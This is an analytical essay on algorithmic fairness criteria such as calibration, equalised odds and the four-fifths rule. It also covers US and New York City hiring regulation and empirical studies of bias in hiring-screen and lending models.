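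Hinsch (2026) makes a bolder universal claim in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, arguing that equal predictive values are the only formal criterion of procedural fairness. This criterion requires predictive parity for negative predictions as well as positive ones. Hinsch objects to false positive rates because they give the risk of error for people who are in fact negative, and a bank that already knew who those people were would not need a prediction. A predictive value is conditional on the prediction, which the bank does know. Hinsch also gives a practical reason for a single criterion, which is that companies can choose the metric that suits their interests if several conflicting ones all count as fair.

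But the coin case counts against equal predictive values as much as against equal error rates. A prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B. Hinsch would tolerate some difference between groups, but a gap this large can arise without any discrimination.

### Are people like coins?

The label on a coin gives that coin's true chance, but a court has no such label for a defendant. The risk scores it uses come from records of how other, similar people behaved. Hertweck and three colleagues argue that this difference matters morally, in a paper that Hertweck summarises in *People are not coins* (2023). In their view, Hedden's result applies to predictions based on data about one individual. Most predictions in data science judge people by data about others, and criteria such as equal error rates may still be necessary for those predictions. Nielsen and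 Stewart, in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024), sympathise with a related objection. They suggest that the coin case may be a different kind of problem, rather than a simplified version of the same one, because true chances are never available in the cases that worry people.

This reply limits Hedden's result but does not overturn it. The coin case still shows that a predictor can be fair without equal error rates. It leaves open whether equal error rates are necessary when a predictor uses other people's records, but that claim needs its own argument. The gap in the coin case can also arise among people, because a predictor may make more mistakes in a group with more borderline cases even if it treats every individual properly.

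### The case for and against equal error rates

The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a version of equalised odds that avoids the coin case. Suppose two defendants are equally harmless, but a court's procedure is worse at recognising harmless people from one defendant's group. It seems unfair that that defendant runs a greater risk of detention. Grant takes equalised odds to be a requirement of procedural fairness, but the usual version compares a prediction with what happened later, whereas his compares the decision with whether the person was qualified when the court made it. If a court may detain only people whose real risk of reoffending is above some level, a defendant below that level is qualified for release, even if she later happens to reoffend. Equalised odds then requires qualified people to have the same chance of release in every group, and likewise for unqualified people.

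Under this version, the question in the coin case is whether each person's coin is more likely than not to land heads. The algorithm answers correctly for everyone, so its error rates are zero in both rooms and equalised odds holds.

Grant's version also suggests why disadvantaged groups might suffer from unequal errors. Someone with few legal ways to earn a living may look like a high risk on paper whether or not she is one, so courts may misjudge low-risk people more often when they come from poor groups than from rich ones. But nobody can observe a person's real risk, so a court cannot tell from its records whether it satisfies this version of equalised odds, and the error rates it can calculate are at best a rough guide. Even if Grant is right about what fairness requires, it does not follow that anyone should optimise the usual metric.

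Robert Long, another philosopher, makes the opposing case in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). His target is equal false positive rates, which are half of equalised odds. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in a group does not give its members a reason to wish they belonged to a group with a lower one.
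2. If a gap in some metric gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness because of that gap.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the gap is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The first premise is the most controversial. A court might detain a Black defendant because of a high COMPAS score, although he would not have reoffended. He could complain that the tool makes this mistake more often with Black defendants than with white ones. Long replies that the group's false positive rate is not this defendant's own risk of error. COMPAS does not use race, so he would have received the same score if he had been white and otherwise the same. Likewise, someone in room B who has a 0.6 coin and gets tails would have received the same wrong prediction in room A.

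But Long's argument depends heavily on keeping everything else the same. If the police stop Black people more often, the defendant might have had a shorter criminal record had he been white, which would give him a reason to wish he belonged to the other group. The argument is strongest where group membership doesn't influence the features the algorithm uses, as in the coin case, and weaker for race and criminal records.

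Castro argues in *Just Machines* that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, using two cases with different stakes. In the first case, a court offers free counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men commit more violent offences, so an accurate and calibrated system flags a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. That seems fair because a man who doesn't need the counselling can decline it, so equal rates are not necessary. In the second, the court denies bail to high-risk defendants and equalises the false positive rates by flagging women at a lower level of risk than men. Some women then go to jail although men with the same risk would go free, so equal rates are not sufficient either.

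### Does calibration survive the same tests?

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that calibration is no better a fairness criterion than equal error rates, and he tests it on an ordinary hiring committee that assesses 500 men and 500 women. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining the experience they need, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones correctly, whatever their sex. It passes 162 qualified and 32 unqualified men, and 18 qualified and 48 unqualified women. So 84% of the men who pass are qualified, compared with only 27% of the women who pass.

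Researchers often test for bias by sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names. They would find no bias in this committee, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks many people would agree that there is none.

He calls the difference between 84% and 27% a lack of calibration. Strictly, it is a failure of predictive parity, which Hedden already rejects as a requirement, because the committee gives verdicts rather than scores. But a similar problem arises for calibration if the committee attaches a probability to each verdict. Of all the applicants who pass, 69% are qualified, but giving each of them a score of 69% would understate the men's chances and overstate the women's. To be calibrated within groups, the committee would have to give a man 84% and a woman 27% for identical applications, which is the kind of difference the researchers are looking for.

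Hedden discusses a simpler version of this conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. A calibrated predictor then has to take each person's room into account. Hedden is inclined to accept this and drop the requirement that a fair algorithm ignore group membership. That choice is harder to accept when the groups are men and women with identical applications than when they are people in different rooms.

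Lippert-Rasmussen also uses Long's argument to challenge calibration. An unqualified man with a 10% chance of passing would have the same chance if he were an unqualified woman, so he has no reason to wish he were a woman. On Long's premises, he therefore has no complaint. Anyone who uses this argument against equal false positive rates has to explain why it doesn't also work against calibration.

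If uncalibrated hiring can be fair but uncalibrated sentencing cannot, there must be a relevant difference between employers and courts. Lippert-Rasmussen considers several possible differences and rejects them. He argues that it does not matter whether an algorithm or a committee decides, since it would be strange for applicants to have a complaint only about the algorithm if both reached the same verdict on every applicant. He also argues that it does not matter that punishment harms people while a job benefits them, since we can also describe a short sentence as a benefit. He concludes that neither calibration nor equal false positive rates is necessary for fairness. He is more confident that courts and employers should meet the same standard than about what that standard should be. He does not claim that courts should adjust scores by race, because they have other concerns, such as preventing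 crime.

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz draw on moral philosophy and decision theory to argue that a lack of calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination. If they are right, an example in which fairness requires calibration does not show that fairness requires it in every setting.

Castro objects that calibrated scores may predict arrests rather than crimes. Imagine a risk tool calibrated to arrests. The police rearrest 80% of the defendants it labels high risk and 20% of those it labels low risk, among Black and white defendants alike. But suppose the police arrest Black people more often for crimes that both groups commit equally often. The tool then overstates how likely Black defendants are to reoffend, so calibration to arrests is not sufficient for fairness. A second tool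 that corrected for the bias in policing would look miscalibrated, because the police would rearrest a larger share of its low-risk Black defendants than of its low-risk white ones. Castro concludes that calibration is not necessary for fairness either.

A defender of calibration can reply that the second tool is calibrated to actual offences, which are what the court cares about. The reply is good, but it has the same problem as Grant's version of equalised odds. A court that has only arrest records cannot check whether a tool is calibrated to actual offences, even if fairness requires this.

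### What a calibrated score means for one person

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for people in different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes this because everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm has given a score of 8 to Emily, a 20-year-old white woman. Her chance of having the predicted outcome seems to depend on which group we put her in:

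| People with a score of 8 | Share who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race and by age, because the share is also 80% for Black people and for 35-year-olds, but not by sex, because the share for men is 92.5%. Philosophers call the choice among such figures the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it. Engineers can calibrate scores within more groups, which may make the scores more accurate. But only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because we can always form a group from the people whom an imperfect predictor gets wrong.

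One could reply that calibration only requires white people with a score of 8 to have the same average risk as Black people with a score of 8. Hu accepts this but thinks it is little comfort to the individuals the algorithm scores. She also questions Hedden's idea of unfairness in virtue of group membership. If a judge acts on Emily's score alone, the statistics don't show whether the judge is treating her as a woman, as a white person or as a 20-year-old.

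Hu's argument undermines a popular reason for caring about calibration, but she leaves open whether there are other reasons, and her example suggests one. A judge who took every score of 8 to mean an 80% risk would overestimate the risk of the women as a group and underestimate that of the men. The women would have a reasonable complaint, even though correcting the scores would not reveal Emily's true risk. So the argument weakens the claim that calibration by race is sufficient for fairness more than it weakens the claim that it is necessary.

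Hu also discusses a direct counterexample to necessity by the philosopher Benjamin Eva. An algorithm predicts drivers' risk from their credit scores alone, giving 5% to drivers with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. Old drivers' true risk is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit, while young drivers' is 3.75% whatever their credit. The algorithm is therefore miscalibrated by age. Among drivers with good credit, it overstates the risk of old drivers more than that of young drivers, and among those with bad credit it does the reverse. Eva thinks the algorithm is fair because these differences cancel out. Hu doubts it, because the algorithm sorts young drivers by credit, which does not predict their risk, and because an old driver with good credit gains nothing from the relative leniency towards old drivers with bad credit. Her objection is convincing, so the example is weaker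 evidence against calibration than the hiring committee example.

### From a necessary condition to a target

Nielsen and Stewart find it hard to judge between calibration and equalised odds, so they look for a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with equalised odds. Their condition, called Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group, inclusive. If 25% of a group would reoffend but everyone in it has a score above 0.25, the scores overstate the group's risk and Spanning fails.

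A small example shows that equalised odds and spanning are compatible. Two groups have three members each. One person in the first group would reoffend, and two in the second would. Everyone who would reoffend has a score of 2/3, and everyone else has a score of 1/3. Equalised odds holds because people with the same outcome have the same score in both groups. Spanning holds because the base rates, 1/3 and 2/3, are within the range of scores. Calibration fails because everyone with a score of 2/3 would reoffend.

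An algorithm can easily satisfy Spanning without being fair. It could give one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1, and score everyone else arbitrarily. Nielsen and Stewart do not claim that Spanning is sufficient for fairness. They reply that fairness may also require equalised odds, and that nobody could use this trick to guarantee both conditions without already knowing the outcomes. In a large population, however, giving everyone a random score between 0 and 1 would come very close. Average scores would be almost the same across groups for people with the same outcome, and every base rate would almost certainly be within the range of scores.

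Calibration and equalised odds are also poor targets on their own. In the earlier lending example, each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 50% in group A and 20% in group B would repay. A model could give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B 0.2. These scores are calibrated within groups, but a lender that approved everyone above 0.3 would lend to all of A and none of B. It would refuse 200 people who would have repaid, purely because of their group. A lottery can satisfy equalised odds. Even if one of these criteria is necessary for fairness, it only rules some systems out. Choosing among the rest requires other reasons, such as how accurate they are and whom their mistakes harm.

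Hedden himself considers it "highly unlikely" that designers should aim to satisfy any simple statistical criterion, including calibration. He compares a predictive algorithm to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. He argues that it would be better to keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes than to complicate the charge with exemptions. Similarly, a society can keep a fair predictor and reduce inequality in other ways, such as by changing how lenders or courts act on the scores. If such measures are not feasible, he thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor.

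## The case for one public standard that everyone must report

A metric can be worth requiring everywhere even if it isn't a correct account of fairness. An official fuel-economy figure is wrong for almost every driver, but buyers can use it to compare cars because every manufacturer runs the same test. Someone who accepts all the counterexamples to calibration and equalised odds could still want a law that makes every employer or lender calculate the same metric in the same way and publish the result.

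One argument for a single standard is that it would let outsiders compare lenders. A regulator or journalist who cannot inspect a lender's model may still be able to find out who got a loan, which is enough to calculate the lender's impact ratio and compare it with another lender's. If lenders could choose their own metrics, the lender in the earlier example could publish its equal error rates while a rival published predictive parity. Nobody could then compare the two reports, even though both would be accurate.

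Hinsch argued that companies' freedom to choose a flattering metric is a reason to look for the one correct criterion. But a law that requires all companies to report the same metric removes this freedom whether or not that metric is correct.

### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe how a company could exploit the choice of fairness metric. They model the term "fairness hacking" on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reports only that one.

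One form of fairness hacking is to keep the metric but change the groups being compared. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 randomly assigned yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time whatever a person's attributes. The algorithm had no bias, but with so many attributes, some groups did much worse than others by chance. By choosing which attributes to publish, a critic could show large gaps and the company could show none.

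They found the same problem in real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes. They trained a model to predict how much people use health care. The gap in true positive rates by race was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8, which just excludes zero. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, here 134. This widened the interval enough to include zero. The 8.4-point gap in selection rates remained significant after the same correction.

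The correction can also be used to cheat. Someone who set out to test only race has made one comparison, not 134, and a company could add irrelevant attributes until the interval was wide enough to hide a real gap. Naming the groups in advance prevents both kinds of cheating.

The other form of fairness hacking is to change the metric while keeping the same groups. On the health survey, 4 of 12 metrics pointed to bias against white people and the other 8 to bias against Black people. These counts seem to record only the direction of each gap, so some of the gaps may be noise. But a correction for multiple comparisons can't prevent this form of hacking, because the metrics measure different things and can give conflicting results even with unlimited data.

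Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers choose the metric and the groups before they see the results, justify the choice and report the uncertainty. They want the metric to suit its purpose, so they don't argue for one metric everywhere. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a company chose its metric before it saw the results. A law that names the metric and the groups makes the choice in advance for everyone.

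But when everyone reports the same metric, they all miss the same biases. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the algorithm 70 percentage points more accurate for one group than for the other. Several metrics showed a significant bias, but demographic parity did not. If demographic parity were the only compulsory metric, a company could report a perfect result for a model that barely worked for half its applicants.

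### The four-fifths rule

US employers have had a public standard of this kind since 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The EEOC enforces the law against job discrimination. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex, race and ethnic group. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages the group.

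The 0.8 threshold does not by itself decide whether an employer can use a procedure. An employer below it can keep the procedure by validating it, which means showing that it measures or predicts how well people do the job. The Guidelines also allow a gap to count against an employer above the threshold if the gap is both statistically and practically significant, and they allow the agencies to disregard a larger gap that rests on small numbers.

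Two examples show why the exceptions are necessary. If an employer hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1.0. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 900 people.

Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, object that people often mistake this rough screen for the legal definition of discrimination. Courts have generally refused to let the ratio decide even whether a plaintiff has an initial case. Raghavan and Kim also think the rule is a poor screen, because it flags practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses some that do.

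The legal test has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.)

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
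3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

An impact ratio is at most evidence for the first step. The second and third steps depend on facts about the job and the alternatives, which selection rates don't measure. So the law has used the metric roughly as its critics would want, as a reason to start an inquiry.

### Who still answers the alarm

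The US government has been withdrawing from the inquiries it used to open when a ratio was low. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which seeks to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible (McGuireWoods, *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI*, 2025). The law firm Dorsey (2025) reports that on 15 September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges that relied on disparate impact. In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed such liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

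On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's Guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, a disparate impact should lead to liability only if it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and selection tests are presumptively job-related. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date of January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

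None of these steps repeals Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate-impact liability. Private plaintiffs can still sue under it, and the law firm Ogletree points out that the EEOC's agenda describes the agency's plans and does not change existing law. So a published impact ratio may help someone bring a case even if no federal official acts on it.

The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that employers who fear liability for a gap will make decisions by race to close it. This argument matters for any public standard with consequences. The Office's example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had broken the law by doing so. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders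 of the EEOC reply that the Court has long treated Title VII's prohibitions on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible, and that the Office's opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

The worry about incentives is reasonable whatever the courts decide about the Constitution. If a low ratio has serious enough consequences for employers, they will treat the ratio as a constraint they must meet, when it was meant as a warning. Requiring employers only to publish the ratio puts less of this pressure on them, but still some, because publication can damage a company's reputation and attract lawsuits.

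The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk and imposes duties on their providers and users, but it doesn't prescribe an impact ratio. Under the Act as passed, these duties start on 2 August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

### A duty to publish in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* comes closer to a pure reporting standard. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received the required notices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor divides the selection rate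 for each sex and each racial or ethnic category used in federal employment reports by the rate for the most selected category.

None of these conditions sets a minimum impact ratio, so Local Law 144 allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 to publish that number and keep using the tool. Any consequences depend on who reads the published ratio.

The city named both the formula and the groups, which removed the two choices that Meding and Hagendorff warn about. But an auditor still has to decide which decisions to count together. A company that sells hiring software to many employers could calculate one ratio for each job, one for each employer, or one for all the applicants it has ever screened.

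### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this decision matters. It uses data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

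Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers rarely consider the others. The company aims to remove bias from every model before a client uses it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven models and found that they were built to avoid adverse impact.

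Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics researchers had done in an earlier analysis, and found that every group's impact ratio was above 0.8. They then applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
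| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models for the flagged positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed the screen.

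### How pooling hides a gap

Pooled figures can look better than the figures for each job when disparities in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely recommends them for finance jobs. The average of the two could look fair, although the warehouse recommendations don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

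But pooling can hide a gap even if every job disadvantages the same group. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, one of which has a much higher pass rate, and most of the Black applicants apply for that one:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 200 of 500 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.75 |
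| Both jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 0.95 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule on its own, but the two pass when their applicants are pooled. The pooled ratio depends both on how the models treat applicants and on which jobs people choose to apply for.

The gaps in the pymetrics data must also have been partly offset in pooling, because the 11,513 missing recommendations are about 7.5% of Black applicants' applications, while the pooled gap between Black and white applicants is only 5.8 percentage points. The study does not separate the effects of cancellation and application patterns.

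### Are the gaps real?

With hundreds of positions, some will have a ratio below 0.8 by luck. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position only if the gap was also statistically significant. Write s for the group's selection rate, s′ for that of the most selected group, n and n′ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the selection rate of the two groups combined. The test statistic is:

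z = (s′ − s) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n′))

A z value of at least 1.96 counts as significant, because a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise only about 5% of the time if the two groups had the same chance of being recommended. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.72, but z is only 1.6, so the position doesn't count. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 5.1.

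Even this test raises false alarms when researchers repeat it hundreds of times. The main results therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the flagged results on average. It ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had equal chances. With m tests, it finds the last result whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, where k is the result's rank, and keeps that result and all those before it. The correction cut the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. Bommasani and colleagues note that the higher number may matter just as much to a regulator, who can investigate any employer with a suspicious gap.

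Luck in the benchmark is unlikely to explain the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. The group that does best at a position becomes the benchmark, and a small group can do best by luck, which makes every other group look worse. But this would affect Hispanic applicants too, and only 6 positions had adverse impact on them, although they are about as numerous in the data as Black applicants.

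The missing data are a more serious limitation. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. They expect their results to understate the problem, because affected applicants and positions are missing from the count. This is plausible for the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if applicants who report their race, or employers who collect it, differ from those who don't. The data are also international, with London the most common city, so the study applies a US rule to many people whom US law doesn't cover.

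Adverse impact in the screen also doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. Under the Guidelines, agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, and if that has no adverse impact, they usually don't pursue its separate parts. Bommasani and colleagues know whom pymetrics recommended but not whom the employers hired. They also could not tell how well the models predict job performance, or whether an equally good model would have had less impact. The Stanford HAI summary's claim that the system "discriminated" against applicants is stronger than the paper's evidence supports.

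### A bad standard or a badly specified one?

The study is mainly evidence against a badly specified standard. Bommasani and colleagues used the four-fifths rule itself to find the gaps, adding a significance test and calculating the ratio for each job. Without an agreed threshold, pymetrics and its critics could have argued about which metric to use before they looked at any job.

The city's guidance on Local Law 144 seems to contain this faulty specification. It describes a vendor that gives an auditor historical data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data. On that reading, pymetrics could have complied fully by publishing its pooled ratios, all 0.90 or higher. An employer might then have relied on them for a position with a ratio of 0.7. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

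That recommendation is hard to apply to positions with little data. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, so a rule requiring a ratio for each position would have produced no reliable result for more than half of them. Companies could also make the problem worse by splitting one job into several titles with few applicants each. A better rule would define what counts as one job, require a ratio for each job with enough applicants, and combine the smaller jobs in a way that allows for their different pass rates. It would also require companies to publish how many applicants have no recorded race. This standard would still be uniform, but it would be longer and more expensive to follow, and part of the impact ratio's appeal is its simplicity. Fixing the level of the calculation would also leave other choices in the formula open, such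 as which groups to compare.

Another weakness is that employers have discretion over whether Local Law 144 applies to them, which limits its effect, according to research cited by Bommasani and colleagues. If the employers with the worst results are the most likely to decide that it doesn't apply, the published ratios will make the whole market look better than it is.

Even a well-specified impact ratio would not detect one of the study's findings, that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each application had been rejected independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. A more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, was also below 10%. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found rejections spread about as they would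 be if each decision were independent. The two datasets cover different kinds of jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the simulated applicants applied only to positions like those they had chosen in reality, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Some of this clustering of rejections might be justified if the games measure abilities that most of the jobs require, but the study has no independent measure of applicants' ability to test this. Either way, the people rejected everywhere they apply could come from all groups in equal proportions, in which case every impact ratio would be 1.0.

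## The case for maximising benefit instead of equalising a statistic

An impact ratio does not show whether a job, a loan or a medical test helps the people who get it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) argues that designers should start with that question. It recommends estimating each person's risk as well as possible and then choosing the policy with the best balance of expected benefits and costs. It accepts that a gap in selection or error rates may prompt a closer look, but argues that such a gap is not usually a reason to change the decisions.

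### One threshold for everyone

Suppose that repaying a loan is worth +1 to the borrower, defaulting is worth −2, and being refused is worth 0. For an applicant with probability p of repaying, the expected benefit of a loan is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A lender that wanted to do the best for its applicants would therefore lend to everyone above two thirds and nobody below, whatever their group. If the lender has enough money for all these loans, this single-threshold policy gives each applicant the highest expected benefit, given what the lender knows, and so also produces the highest expected total.

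Suppose this policy gives two groups different selection rates. To equalise them, the lender makes 100 more loans in the group with the lower rate, to people with a 50% chance of repaying. About 50 of them gain 1 unit and about 50 lose 2, so the group loses 50 units in expectation. The lender could instead refuse people in the other group whose chance of repaying is above two thirds, but that would harm them without helping anyone.

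Corbett-Davies and colleagues find the same problem in diabetes screening. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race, using a survey of about 15,000 US adults. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, as some medical researchers suggest, would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans would bring both figures to 75%. But some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would be screened at a risk too low to justify it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest benefit violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates, as the best predictor did in the coin example.

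The argument for a single threshold works only if people agree about the stakes, the stakes are the same for everyone, and a decision about one person doesn't affect others. If the stakes differ, the best threshold does too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that a policymaker might set a higher bar for detaining single parents than for people without children, because detaining a parent does more harm. Their view therefore allows people to be treated differently, but only for reasons based on consequences.

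### What good estimates require

A single threshold can produce harsh results when the estimates are poor. In the earlier lending example, the 320 borrowers in group B had a 50% chance of repaying. With stakes of +1 and −2, their loans left them worse off by 160 units in total, while the 500 loans in group A left borrowers better off by 200. A lender that maximised borrowers' expected benefit would therefore keep all of A's loans and make none in B, although 200 people in B would repay.

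Corbett-Davies and colleagues could reply that the lender should look for better information about B, or offer a smaller loan that does less damage if the borrower defaults. They recommend estimating risk separately from deciding what to do about it, since there are often more than two options. This is reasonable, but better information costs money, and a lender might find it cheaper to refuse everyone in B.

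Poor data can also harm a group while leaving the scores calibrated. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added errors to Asian patients' ages and body mass indexes, the risk estimates moved towards the group's average. The share of Asian patients above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%, which would mean more unnecessary tests, yet the scores remained calibrated. They therefore recommend checking calibration but don't consider it sufficient.

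Accurate risk estimates sometimes need to take group membership into account. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index. If a model leaves out race, an estimated risk of 1.5% corresponds to a real risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Similarly, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that using race or sex can be illegal, reduce trust or encourage false beliefs about innate differences, and that these drawbacks may sometimes outweigh the gain in accuracy.

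### Why many fairness constraints leave everyone with a worse option

A college can't admit every applicant who would benefit, and the people who run it may disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that a fairness criterion is often a poor way to settle that disagreement. They show that a policy satisfying any of several causal definitions of fairness is almost always dominated, meaning that everyone who wants more preparation and more diversity would prefer some other feasible policy, however they weigh the two. The policies that aren't dominated make up the Pareto frontier. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* includes a similar result for ordinary equalised odds.

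The reasoning for equalised odds goes roughly as follows:

1. If a college admits a weaker applicant and rejects a stronger one from the same group, swapping them improves preparation and leaves diversity unchanged. A policy on the frontier must therefore admit each group's applicants from the top down.
2. With two groups and a fixed number of places, the only remaining choice is how many places each group gets.
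3. Equalised odds imposes two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not.
4. One choice can usually satisfy one condition, but it would satisfy both only by coincidence. A college that insists on both must give up the top-down order or leave places empty. Another policy could then admit a class that is both better prepared and more diverse.

The result applies when places are limited and applicants' scores vary continuously, without large numbers of ties. Everyone must also agree on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room, and on how to rank applicants within each group, although they can disagree about how much diversity matters. "Almost always" means that exceptions exist but are as unlikely as a dart hitting one exact point.

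The result does not cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates. Each imposes only one condition, so a college may be able to satisfy it by choosing the right split of places.

Counterfactual fairness has a more extreme consequence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million college applicants, with places for a quarter of them. The only policies that satisfied counterfactual fairness gave every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test score. This happens when changing an applicant's race in the causal model could lead to any other test score. If the change always moved the score by the same amount, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness by using a different cut-off for each group.

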